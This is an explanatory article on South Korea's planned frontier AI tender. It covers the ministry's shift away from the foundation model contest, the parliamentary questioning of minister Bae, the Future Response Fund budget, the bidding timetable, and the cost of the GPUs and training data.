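# The tender for the lead developer of South Korea's 4.7 trillion won frontier AI project

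## The frontier AI project and why it has a separate tender

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT plans to hold an open tender to choose the lead developer of a national AI model that would rank near the best in the world. The ministry calls this the frontier AI project. The state would invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the winning company or group in exchange for shares, rather than give it a grant. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. 박 (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, for the news site ZDNet Korea, that the budget includes 4.6 trillion won for the processors, data and skilled people needed to start on the model. As of 6 December 2026, the call for bids is due, and the ministry hopes to name the winner as early as February 2027.

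A frontier model is an AI model whose ability and breadth match the best in the world at the time. That standard keeps rising, so a country that sets out to build one has to aim for the level the leading models will have reached when it finishes. A technology-law specialist at Korea University, 이 (2026), in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, wrote in August that Korean models were improving fast but the leading foreign models were improving faster, and that a considerable gap remained.

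Training such a model takes chips, text, expertise and capital on a scale that few companies can manage. The developer feeds a neural network a vast body of text, cut into tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words), and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to reduce its errors. Training runs for weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, the type of processor used to train AI models. A badly planned run can waste much of the money spent on it, which makes engineers with experience of large runs scarce and expensive. For 2027 the ministry planned to buy 10,000 GPUs of the class of Vera Rubin, a new generation from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

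Korea already runs a contest to develop home-grown foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which other companies can build services. The contest, called Dokpamo for short in Korean, began in June 2025. Teams must show that they can design a model, assemble its data and carry out the main training themselves, so that Korean services need not all depend on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The target is at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models. The ministry supplies GPUs and data and eliminates teams in rounds. Three of the original five teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, and each team has about 1,000 GPUs. The third round will leave two finalists in February 2027, and the state will continue to support them until the end of that year, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

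### From a budget line to a tender

The ministry moved in stages towards a second programme with a higher aim, which was not an obvious step because the contest already aims close to the world's best. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung traces the rethink to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, a Q&A with Ryu, the ministry consulted companies and experts from April until mid-June. The idea was still unofficial in late August.

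The funding became public first, on 1 September, when the cabinet approved a budget proposal with 5.6 trillion won for top-tier AI models and related technology, the largest item in the ministry's AI spending. 서 listed 3.85 trillion won of this for GPUs, 800 billion won for data and 25 billion won for a talent programme. Officials were then talking about linking the new work to the contest, and 서 expected that to happen after the contest's third evaluation.

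The figure of 4.7 trillion won appeared a week later, on 8 September, along with the Korean word for an investment in shares, 출자. 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reports that the money would come through a new public fund, the Future Response Fund. An official said the same day that the exact details were still undecided, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The three budget items from 1 September total 4.675 trillion won, which is presumably why some later accounts round the sum to 4.7 trillion and others round it down to 4.6 trillion.

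By the end of the month the contest's future looked doubtful. Korean media reported that the ministry was reviewing the whole scheme, including whether to hold the final evaluation, and was considering a special purpose company, one created for a single project, for the frontier model. The ministry replied that it saw the need to concentrate money on top-tier models but had not decided to end the contest or set up such a company. On the night of 29 September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also a deputy prime minister, wrote on Facebook that the third round would go ahead as planned. Bae wrote that Korea should pursue frontier AI as well, but that much of industry needed cheaper and more specialised models. A month earlier, though, Bae had criticised the contest's evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards".

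In the Korea Times article *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, Nam (2026) reports that Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the AI landscape had changed, since American and Chinese models were already advancing when the government designed the contest. "What was lacking was our strategy," Han wrote. An unnamed industry official worried more about the companies, which had put significant resources into the contest and produced results, and argued that any frontier project had to connect to the existing one.

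Ryu's briefing of 2 October settled on two tracks, one for a frontier model and one for spreading existing Korean models through industry. The contest would still produce two finalists, but they would not automatically receive the frontier funding. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) described a new competition in place of an automatic extension. Ryu said that companies outside the contest, including startups, deserved a fair chance.

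Even so, the briefing left reporters repeating the same questions. Ryu had said that the contest's goal would rise to frontier level and that the change was best described as evolution or spread, which sounded to many like the end of the contest under its old terms. That night the ministry said in a further statement that the frontier AI project was a separate new undertaking that neither stopped nor replaced the contest. It said the confusion had arisen while officials were explaining that the two had some connection. The finalists can either join the frontier project or develop their models for particular industries, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, but how they would join was still undecided. Almost two weeks later, the columnist 유 (2026) wrote in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that the selection criteria and the form of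 support were still unclear to the companies expected to bid.

### The case for a bigger, concentrated project

The ministry's main argument is that the contest was too small. Ryu said companies and experts agreed after the release of Mythos that AI competition had moved to a different level. The ministry concluded that handing out 1,000 GPUs at a time would not bring a Korean company within reach of a frontier model.

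In the fuller transcript by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu says he asked companies and experts whether Korea could close the gap by keeping the elimination format and giving each contestant more GPUs. By his account, they agreed that the country had to stop dividing its resources and concentrate them. Nam quotes Ryu as saying that the contestants themselves shared this view and said that competing at the frontier would take something like the new project.

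This is some evidence, but the public has only the ministry's summary of it, and Ryu names no company in either account. The contestants also had an interest in agreeing that the present funding was too small, because much more public money was on offer. But pooling is risky for each of them, because a concentrated project can leave a contestant out entirely, whereas a larger contest would have given every surviving team more chips. Their acceptance of the principle despite that risk lends it some weight. Pooling also makes technical sense, because a training run uses its processors together, and three clusters of 1,000 GPUs working on separate models are not equivalent to one cluster of 3,000.

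Ryu said that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar sum from private investors might produce a model close to China's best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper ETNews, gives the more ambitious aim of overtaking the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Ryu's quoted words support the lower target. The ministry was still asking experts what level of performance would persuade the public that the money had been well spent.

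Bae's argument is more political. The minister has warned that a country without its own frontier model could become subordinate to those that have one, and that the gap between the two groups could grow far wider. Ryu likewise called the model a national security and strategic asset. This reasoning would justify paying for a Korean model even if it trailed the leaders somewhat, provided it was good enough to fall back on.

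None of this explains a separate tender. The contest was already concentrating resources round by round and would select its two strongest teams within months. The Korea University specialist 이 reached the same conclusion in an August column, arguing that two parallel programmes with nearly the same purpose would duplicate goals and support. 이 wrote that the government should first consider turning the contest into the frontier project, as one continuous scheme, and should also ask whether cutting the three teams to two was still the best way to use them.

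### Why the finalists did not simply get the work

The ministry had begun with much the same idea, Bae told parliament on 23 October, at the closing session of its annual audit of ministries. Under the first plan, the two companies that survived the contest's third evaluation would develop the frontier model. As the planned GPU support grew, so did the worry about *molajugi*, piling support onto a favoured recipient. Bae said the contest provided about 1,000 GPUs per company, and a sudden jump to 10,000 or more would prompt accusations of favouritism. After talks with the budget authorities, the ministry decided instead to choose the developer through a separate open call, and to buy shares rather than give a grant (이, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 기업 몰아주기 우려에 사업 구조 변경"*).

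Bae's tenfold figure compares one company's GPUs with the whole project's. The budget proposal covered 10,000 GPUs in total, so two finalists sharing them equally would have had about 5,000 each, five times their present number. Their computing power would have risen more than fivefold, because the contest uses Nvidia's older B200 chips. Either way, the prize would have changed greatly after the companies had entered.

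That is the best reason for an open call, and it holds even if the contest picks its finalists perfectly. When companies decided in 2025 whether to enter, and with which partners, they understood that winning meant around 1,000 GPUs. Some that stayed out might have competed hard for 10,000. Giving the larger prize to the winners of the smaller one would have shut those companies out of a competition that the government never announced. Shares in the favoured company address another part of the complaint by giving the public a claim on its earnings.

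Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, and Ryu had given a more practical reason at the October briefing. Choi said the ministry did not want to pick a developer just because it had taken part in the contest, and was looking for the structure that would use such a large sum most effectively. Ryu said an outside company might have better technology than the finalists, and any bonus for the finalists would have to be fair to that company.

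The bonus could partly restore the old plan. Ryu acknowledged that the finalists had formed expectations under the contest and that the government owed them some consideration, perhaps an incentive or priority in the selection, as long as it did not distort the allocation of resources. A small bonus would respect those expectations with little disadvantage to anyone else, but a large one would bring back the head start that the open call was meant to remove. In October the ministry had not decided on an incentive or priority.

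### Who decided, and on what record

Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker of the People Power Party, pressed Bae on the project at two audit sessions. At the first, on 6 October, Park asked who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won in shares, where and how, and whether Bae and a few others had arranged it inside the ministry. Bae answered that the project was still at the idea stage and that some minutes had not been written up. According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*, he said that he had proposed it himself and that discussions with the budget authorities and the presidential office had followed. When Park asked again for the meeting papers, Bae said that he would have to consult other ministries and the presidential office before releasing them.

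By 23 October Park had more specific complaints, and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, gives the closest account of the exchange. Park said the ministry was pursuing a state project worth 5 trillion won without handing over even the internal document that proposed it. Bae replied that there had been many discussions, some with minutes and some without, and that parliament had received everything officially on record. That may well be true, but Bae's answer amounts to conceding Park's point, because even complete records cannot show how officials reached a decision in meetings without minutes.

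Park also asked why the ministry would not release the draft budget that it said it had submitted on 29 May. Bae answered that the budget authorities objected because no such draft had ever gone to parliament, and that lawmakers could read it but not receive a copy. The ministry made this first request for money before its consultation with companies and experts ended in mid-June, which is normal because ministries file early and revise over the summer. But the draft would show how large the project was in May, and perhaps whether the two finalists were still meant to receive it, so it could be used to check Bae's account of the change.

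Bae was firmer about the president's role, saying that President Lee Jae-myung had not ordered the project. The ministry had presented it at a fiscal strategy meeting and a policy briefing that the president attended, but Bae had not heard his reaction directly. This is consistent with the earlier statement about talks with the presidential office. By this account the project was Bae's idea, but it is still unclear which meeting approved it.

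An open tender doesn't address any of these complaints, because it governs the choice of a developer, and Park was asking about the earlier decision to spend this much on one project in exchange for shares. Parliament has since approved the budget, which gives the spending democratic authority but doesn't fill the gaps in the record. A well-documented tender, with published criteria and scores, could at least prevent similar gaps when the ministry picks the winner.

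The tender most directly addresses Park's charge of privilege. Park argued that a company with 16 trillion won in capital, 5 trillion of it public and 11 trillion private, could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group. Bae replied that the ministry had adopted the new call and the purchase of shares to prevent that, and that it had not decided whether to create a special purpose company at all. This is a good answer to the fear that the government had chosen the beneficiary in advance, provided that the criteria do not fit one bidder too closely, but it does not answer the fear of concentration. The first plan would have divided the work between two companies, while the tender may give all of it to one company or one group, because the ministry came to believe that dividing resources was the problem. Wider concern about concentration continued after the budget vote. Park Ji-hwan,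 who heads the Korean company ThinkforBL, said of the AI budget as a whole that the government had to correct the blind spots that lopsided allocation creates (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

Park Jeong-ha's remaining objection was that raising 11 trillion won would burden business. Bae said the form of the investment was still under discussion, and neither 이 nor 서 reports a direct answer about the burden. An open tender formally makes the burden voluntary, since no company has to bid. But it offers less protection to a large company if the government or a bidder asks it to invest, because the company may find it awkward to refuse a project that its own regulator describes as a matter of national security.

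## The steps from the budget vote to the launch

The tender has seven steps, from parliament's approval of the money to the start of work in March 2027. Parliament approved the money on 2 December 2026. By 6 December there was no sign of the second step, the public notice inviting bids.

| Step | Who acts | Planned date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and fund approval | National Assembly | Done on 2 December 2026 | Nothing for 2027 |
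| Public notice | Science ministry | Soon after the budget vote | Exact date, selection criteria, performance target |
| Applications | Companies and consortiums | No date yet | Deadline, role of foreign investors |
| Evaluation | Science ministry and Korea Development Bank | No date yet | Length, and which review comes first |
| Selection | Science ministry | February 2027 at the earliest | One winner or several |
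| Investment contract | The state and the winner | Between selection and payment | Form and terms of the investment |
| Launch | Lead developer | March 2027 | Whether the state's money arrives by then |

In October the ministry's officials touched on all of these except the contract, which the state will need before it can buy shares.

### The budget and the new fund

Parliament had to pass both the 2027 budget and the law creating the Future Response Fund, which will pay for the shares, and did so on 2 December. Of the 251 lawmakers present, 181 voted for the budget, 34 voted against and 36 abstained, according to 박's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (2026). The fund's law passed by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026).

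The legal deadline for parliament to pass the budget is 2 December, and parliament often misses it. By 박's count, this budget is only the fourth to meet the deadline since a procedural reform in 2014. A late vote would have delayed every later step.

The fund was the main dispute in the budget talks. On the morning of the vote, the parties agreed to create it but to cut its project spending from the government's proposed 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. The frontier AI project depends on the fund, but the parties made the cut mostly by moving spending elsewhere. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, reports that 11 projects worth 6.9 trillion won went to the general budget and other funds. The ones 임 names, none of which concerns AI, are child, birth and marriage benefits, rental housing for young people and the relocation of public institutions.

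The fund collects tax revenue above its long-term trend, and a semiconductor boom has made this excess very large. It will start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (about $150 billion), most of it held in reserve. The fund's growth account, which covers AI development, has 13.7 trillion won to spend in 2027, and the frontier investment would take about a third of that. As 이 explained in October, the bill let this account lend money and buy shares as well as give grants. *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과...자체 변경 범위 축소·국채 상환 근거 마련* (송, 2026) describes amendments on other matters, namely the government's freedom to change the fund's spending plan and the use of spare money to repay state debt.

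The first of those amendments could still affect the project. The government may now change a major spending item by up to 20 percent without parliament's consent, down from 30 percent in the original bill. If the frontier investment counts as one such item, the government could raise or cut it by up to about 0.9 trillion won, compared with 1.4 trillion under the original bill.

Money for later years is less certain. 임 reports that the National Assembly Budget Office, which advises parliament on public finances, expects above-trend tax revenue in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. The reserve could pay for projects for a while after that, but a developer seeking a second state investment, perhaps for a successor model, would have to compete with every other project the fund has started.

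### Whether 4.6 trillion won is a cut

The final budget provides 4.6 trillion won, while Ryu said about 4.7 trillion in October. The difference is almost certainly due to rounding, since the exact sum in the September proposal was 4.675 trillion.

Park Jeong-ha had also used the lower figure before parliament changed anything, in a question to Bae about 4.6 trillion won at the audit session on 6 October. The ministry's total for AI also suggests that there was no real cut. 김 reported the day after the vote that it was still 9.4 trillion won, the level of the September proposal. The exact September total was 9.4211 trillion, so a real cut from 4.675 to 4.6 trillion would have lowered it to 9.346 trillion, unless parliament had added a similar amount to other AI programmes.

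연 (2026), in *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자*, and 박's ZDNet Korea article on the ministry's budget both give the 4.6 trillion won without dividing it among GPUs, data and talent. The split could therefore shift slightly, but a bidder can plan on the sum announced in October.

### The public notice

The science ministry publishes the tender notice, and it has no formal reason to wait now that the budget has passed. Ryu said in October that the ministry was preparing to invite bids as soon as parliament approved the money. Neither 김 nor 박, writing on 3 December about the final budget, mentions an open call. A gap of a few days means little, but bidders still have no official terms to work from.

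Choi said at the briefing on 2 October that, under the budget process, the ministry could not announce the details before the budget was final. Nam reported on 5 October that the ministry would announce its criteria for applicants later that month, but Choi's statement had already made that doubtful.

The criteria do not seem to have appeared, and were still missing when 유 wrote in mid-October. On 18 November, two weeks before the budget vote, Eom Yeol, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, spoke at a breakfast meeting in Seoul covered by 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*. Eom said that people agreed the state and business needed to invest more boldly, but that what to support and how to support it were still under discussion. Eom also expected talks in parliament to clarify how the frontier project would relate to the contest.

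The notice will have to set a performance target, because Ryu has dropped the "vague" goal of 95 percent of a frontier model's performance and wants something more concrete. It will also need rules on private money, the form of the state's investment and any advantage for the contest's finalists. A company can prepare a technical plan without knowing these things, but its board can hardly commit large sums before seeing the venture's ownership terms.

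### Who may apply

Single companies, consortiums and special purpose companies may all apply, according to the ministry's October statement, which IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026) relays from Reuters. The ministry hopes that startups, large companies, universities and researchers will all play leading roles.

That hope probably does not mean that a university could bid alone. The three permitted forms of bidder are companies or groups, so a university would most naturally join a consortium. Startups may bid in their own name, but every bidder has to match the state's investment with private investment. Few startups could raise that much without a large backer, so in practice most would also need partners.

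Ryu's answers mention the contest's finalists and companies that never entered, but not the companies it has eliminated. The ministry has said nothing that would exclude the eliminated companies, and it would be odd to admit a company that had never competed but turn away one that had reached the last three.

In 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu says the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to allow foreign investment. A group that wants a foreign investor can't finalize its membership until the ministry decides.

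Founding a special purpose company before the bid deadline would also be slow, because the partners must agree on how much each contributes and who runs it. That work would be wasted if the bid failed, so most groups would presumably rather bid as a consortium and found the company only after winning. The ministry has not said whether it would accept that.

### One winner or several

The ministry's statements all suggest a single winning bid. Ryu describes an "anchor" company with other companies around it. According to 이, the ministry was considering which kind of company should be the anchor and how several companies might form an alliance. One bid could therefore include many companies, with one in charge.

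Still, the ministry has not ruled out two winners. The Korean phrase officials use for the winner, 출자 대상 ("investment target"), can be singular or plural. Splitting the money would contradict the ministry's case for concentrating resources, but it might appeal to officials whom critics accuse of favouring one group. Bidders need to know how many winners there will be before they choose their partners, because two strong companies would have less reason to join forces if both could win separately.

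### Evaluation, selection and contract

The ministry will evaluate the bids but has not yet published its method. The Korea Development Bank, a state-owned bank that finances industrial policy, will also carry out a financial review because the state is buying shares. Programmes that only lend out GPUs do not need this review. Ryu warned in October that the review would take considerable time for an investment of almost 5 trillion won, but he did not say how long.

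It is also unclear whether the bank would finish its review before the ministry names a winner. If it did, the winner would start with its finances already approved, but there would be very little time to complete the review before a February selection. A later review would let the ministry choose a winner in February, but the bank could then object to the company the ministry had just announced.

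After the selection, the state and the winner would agree on an investment contract that sets the price of the shares and the rights that go with them. If the winner is a consortium that needs a new company, its members would have to found it by then. The private investors would also have to commit their money by then, unless the ministry requires binding commitments with the bids. The fund begins in 2027, so the state could not pay before January of that year.

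In its statement, the ministry said development would start in March. Ryu was more cautious at the briefing, saying that the ministry would choose the recipient in February "at the earliest" and begin as soon as possible.

### How tight the timetable is

The end of February is less than 13 weeks after the budget vote. For comparison, the foundation model contest took about six weeks from call to selection, including two for evaluation. The ministry published the call on 20 June 2025, gave teams about a month to apply and announced the five it had chosen in early August.

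If the notice appears on 14 December and again gives bidders a month, bids would be due in mid-January. The ministry and the bank would then have about six weeks to review them before the end of February. The 2025 evaluation took a third of that time, so the plan is possible in theory.

The bids are much harder to prepare, however. In 2025 teams were competing for GPUs, data and other support, and did not have to sell the state a stake. This time they may have to raise several trillion won from investors, agree on who would control the project and get approval from several boards, and do all of this over the New Year. More time would help newcomers most, since companies that already have partners and a working model could bid quickly. But each week added to the bidding period would shorten the review, unless the ministry gives up its February date.

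### Bidding before the contest has a result

The third round of the contest began in September and runs until the end of January, and the ministry expects to finish judging it in mid-February. The ministry will choose the two finalists in February 2027, according to its written statement of 2 October and Ryu's answers to reporters. Some coverage instead dates the choice to the end of 2026.

On the calendar above, companies would submit their frontier bids about a month before the ministry names the finalists. An AI industry figure who had served as an expert judge in the contest criticised the overlap to 이, saying companies were bound to be confused when a new programme began before the evaluation of the old one had finished.

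The ministry could avoid this by setting the deadline after the contest's result, but it would then have to give up the February date. If it accepted bids until 19 February, for example, it would have nine days to evaluate them and complete a financial review that Ryu expects to be slow.

The overlap is a burden for LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. They would have to write a bid for the larger project during the last weeks of a contest that could eliminate them, probably using many of the same senior engineers for both. They would also be looking for partners while their own standing was uncertain. If the three teams are equally strong, an investor who joins one of them in January takes a one-in-three risk that the contest will eliminate it a month later. The group could presumably still bid, but its leader would have just lost a public test of the same skill. Ryu has said the ministry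 would take the contest's results into account when choosing the recipient of the investment.

Outsiders could spend December and January entirely on their bids, but they cannot tell how much a contest they never entered will count. Some may decide that the finalists have too great an advantage and either stay away or join one of the three teams without knowing which two will survive.

The overlap saves at least a month, which gives the ministry a reason to accept these drawbacks. If it waited until mid-February to publish the notice and then moved as fast as in 2025, it would name a winner around the beginning of April, not counting any extra time for the bank. The ministry could reduce the drawbacks by stating in the notice exactly what finalists would gain, and by letting groups change their membership after the contest ends. If it settled the finalists' advantage only after learning who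 they were, a losing bidder could reasonably suspect that the ministry had designed the rule for a particular company.

### Signs of a slipping schedule

The date of the notice will be the first sign of whether a winner is likely to be chosen in February. A process as quick as the one in 2025 would have to begin by 14 January to finish by 28 February, with no extra time for the financial review. A February winner would be doubtful if the notice came in the first days of January, and very unlikely if it came after the middle of the month.

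A notice that appears on time but leaves out the terms of the state's investment would also be a warning, because bidders couldn't commit money until a supplement came out. An extended deadline or a second call would suggest that too few companies had applied, or that the ministry had changed the terms to attract them. Delays in the contest could also delay the tender, because the ministry wants to use the contest's results. If the third round runs into February, the choice of a lead developer will probably be late too.

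A delay after the selection would be harder to see. The ministry could announce a winner in February and then negotiate over the shares for months, while the winner started work on schedule in March with chips it already had but without the state's money. The date the two sides sign the investment contract will therefore measure progress better than the date of the announcement.

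## The chips and data the winner would receive

Under the September proposal, 82 percent of the public money (3.85 trillion won) would go on the 10,000 GPUs, 17 percent (800 billion won) on the trillion tokens of training data and about half of one percent (25 billion won) on the talent programme.

The data budget has grown fastest. The ministry had 30 billion won for frontier-level data in 2026 (장, 2026, *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*), so the new sum is almost 27 times as large. GPU spending rises by 85 percent, from 2.08 trillion won.

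The 25 billion won for talent may not reach the winner. 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*, counts it within the 4.7 trillion won, but Nam lists only GPUs and data in the investment. Those two items come to 4.65 trillion won, which also rounds to 4.7 trillion. 장 describes the talent item as a training programme, and it would be odd to fund training by buying a company's shares. If an experienced engineer costs 250 million won a year, the talent money would employ only 100 of them for a year.

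The winner would have ten times as many GPUs as a finalist in the foundation model contest. By Nvidia's ratings, each of the winner's Vera Rubin GPUs would do nearly four times as much training arithmetic per second as one of the contest's B200s, so the winner would have nearly 40 times a finalist's computing power.

### What 385 million won per GPU pays for

Dividing 3.85 trillion won by 10,000 gives 385 million won per GPU, or about $286,000 at the exchange rate used by The Korea Herald. Nvidia's main Vera Rubin product is a rack (a cabinet of linked servers) with 72 GPUs. At this price, a rack would cost 27.7 billion won, or about $20.6 million, which is almost certainly too much for the processors alone.

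In their September accounts in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조…AI 9.4조원 '84.3% 증액'*, 장, 서 and 박 (2026) do not say what else the money covers. The best guide is what the ministry paid for GPUs in the previous two years, which 최 (2026) reported in June in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*.

| Budget year | Public money | GPUs | Won per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.5 trillion won | 13,000 of earlier generations | 115 million |
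| 2026 | 2.08 trillion won | 7,688 B300 and 2,016 Vera Rubin | 214 million |
| 2027 | 3.85 trillion won | 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class | 385 million |

The price per GPU has more than tripled in two years, partly because the newer chips are faster. The ministry also attributed the 2026 rise to more expensive memory and storage. If each Vera Rubin GPU in the 2026 order cost 385 million won, the B300s would have cost about 170 million won each. The 2027 price could therefore be in line with the previous order, but no separate prices are available to confirm this.

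The 2026 programme paid for installation and operating support as well as GPUs, according to its full title, which 최 (2026), in *[단독] 2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*, reported in May. If the ministry budgets the same way for 2027, the 385 million won would include servers, networking, installation and some running costs.

The GPU budget probably would not include a new building. In 2026 the ministry chose three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, to install the GPUs in data centres and offer them as a service. Ten thousand GPUs with their cooling might draw about 50 megawatts. At 180 won per kilowatt-hour, roughly what Korean industry pays, a full year of electricity at that level would cost about 80 billion won, or 2 percent of the GPU budget.

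The ministry seems to intend to buy the chips, although the Korean word in the budget, 확보 ("secure"), could also cover a lease. Elsewhere in the same budget, officials refer explicitly to renting. A separate project to give the public free AI services has 250 billion won, which 서 reports would cover the rent of about 2,000 B200s and other costs, so a year's rent is at most 125 million won per chip. The 385 million won would therefore rent a B200 for at least three years, but a chip nearly four times as fast for perhaps only one, so the price alone doesn't rule out a lease.

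The winner could still use purchased chips to train a second model in 2028 or 2029, while a one-year lease would leave it looking for new money as soon as it had trained the first. The ministry also has to decide whether the chips would count as part of its payment for the shares.

### Delivery, space and power

Nvidia's production is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 1 December that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. Korea's 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 racks, about four days' output at that rate.

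There is a queue for AI servers, however. 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 엔비디아 베라 루빈 서버 경쟁 막 올랐다…韓도 도입 채비* reports that the American server maker Dell had $95 billion of unfilled orders for them at the end of July. Korea's GPU budget, about $2.9 billion, is 3 percent of that. A budget of this size gives Korea some influence with suppliers, but not enough to expect them to serve it before the largest cloud companies.

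Finding a suitable data centre looks harder. An ordinary server rack uses less than 10 kilowatts, while a Vera Rubin rack uses more than 200 (강, 2026, *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다*). Air cooling could cope with chips up to the B300 but struggles with this much heat, so Naver Cloud is redesigning its server rooms to carry liquid directly to the chips. Floor space is much less of a problem. Naver plans to fit 1,008 GPUs into 45 pyeong (about 150 square metres), so ten such rooms would hold the whole order.

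A Japanese project gives a better idea of the power the winner would need. Noetra, a state-backed consortium, is building a 140-megawatt site for 27,500 GPUs of the same generation, according to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026). Counting the whole site, that is about 5.1 kilowatts per GPU, so 10,000 GPUs would need about 51 megawatts. Their racks alone would use at least 28 megawatts.

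The September budget coverage names no site for the chips, and the Korean projects it mentions are too small or too late. The ministry's planned test site for data centre equipment has a capacity of 10 megawatts. A national AI computing centre had only started construction by September. The IT services company LG CNS plans an 80-megawatt AI data centre in the city of Cheonan, which would be large enough but is not due until the first half of 2028. Dividing the chips among several existing data centres would be quicker but would lose much of the benefit of pooling them, because links between distant buildings are much slower than links within one.

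The 2026 purchase shows how long the ordinary route takes. The ministry published the notice on 12 March, the same day as 최's article about it, *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* (2026), and confirmed the three cloud companies on 8 June. Naver Cloud and Samsung SDS will offer their Vera Rubin GPUs in stages from the first half of 2027, ten to fifteen months after the notice. If the ministry published a similar notice in early January 2027 and matched that pace, the new chips would come into use between November 2027 and April 2028.

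The process could go faster this time. Nvidia had only just begun full production when the ministry placed the 2026 order, but it now ships in volume. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn also plan to sell containers with seven racks and their cooling preassembled. Nvidia says these can cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site is ready. Korea would need 20 containers, and the site would still need about 50 megawatts of power. If the state paid in cash, the winner could also order its own chips and avoid a second public tender.

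Even so, it is very unlikely that all 10,000 chips will be running in March. The ministry does not plan to name the winner before February. Until it does, nobody can match the chips to a data centre, unless the ministry chooses one first and requires every bidder to accept it.

Work could still start in March on other chips. In September 장 reported a plan to use 7,000 GPUs the government already had, then another 8,000 rented from the private sector, before the 10,000 new ones. But this was a month before the ministry separated the frontier AI project from the contest, so the winner may not get all of them. The two finalists will use 2,000 GPUs in 2027, and if those come from the government's 7,000, at most 5,000 would be left. That is enough for a developer to clean its data and train small models to test a design before committing the whole cluster.

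### What the data money would buy

The data budget comes to 0.8 won per token. A 100,000-word book in English is about 130,000 tokens, so its rights holder would receive about 104,000 won ($77) at this price. That is a modest payment for the right to train a commercial model on the book, though it is more than a copy would normally sell for.

The contest gives some idea of the data the frontier project might buy. In 2026 the ministry budgeted 8.7 billion won, in two equal rounds, for training data that all the teams could share. The frontier project has 92 times as much to spend on data. The shared data includes problem sets, university textbooks and recorded lectures, according to *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지* (강, 2026). Such material teaches a model to reason through problems step by step better than ordinary web text does.

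In August the ministry released 1.56 trillion tokens of data that the contest's original five teams had built with public money, as 최 (2026) describes in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*. Any bidder can download all of it for free. Upstage supplied 1 trillion tokens of general training text, and SK Telecom supplied difficult reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law. Paying 800 billion won for a smaller amount of new data makes sense only if it is much better or covers things the free collection lacks.

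Experts cannot produce all of the trillion tokens, though. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Jason Lee, 2026), a blog post that collects reported data prices, cites rates of $75 to $200 an hour for specialists who write and judge training examples. If an expert at the bottom of that range produces 1,000 finished words an hour, or about 1,300 tokens, each token costs about 78 won, and the whole budget would buy some 10 billion tokens, 1 percent of the target. The trillion will have to consist mostly of existing books, articles and recordings, or of text that other AI models generate, with a small amount of expert work added.

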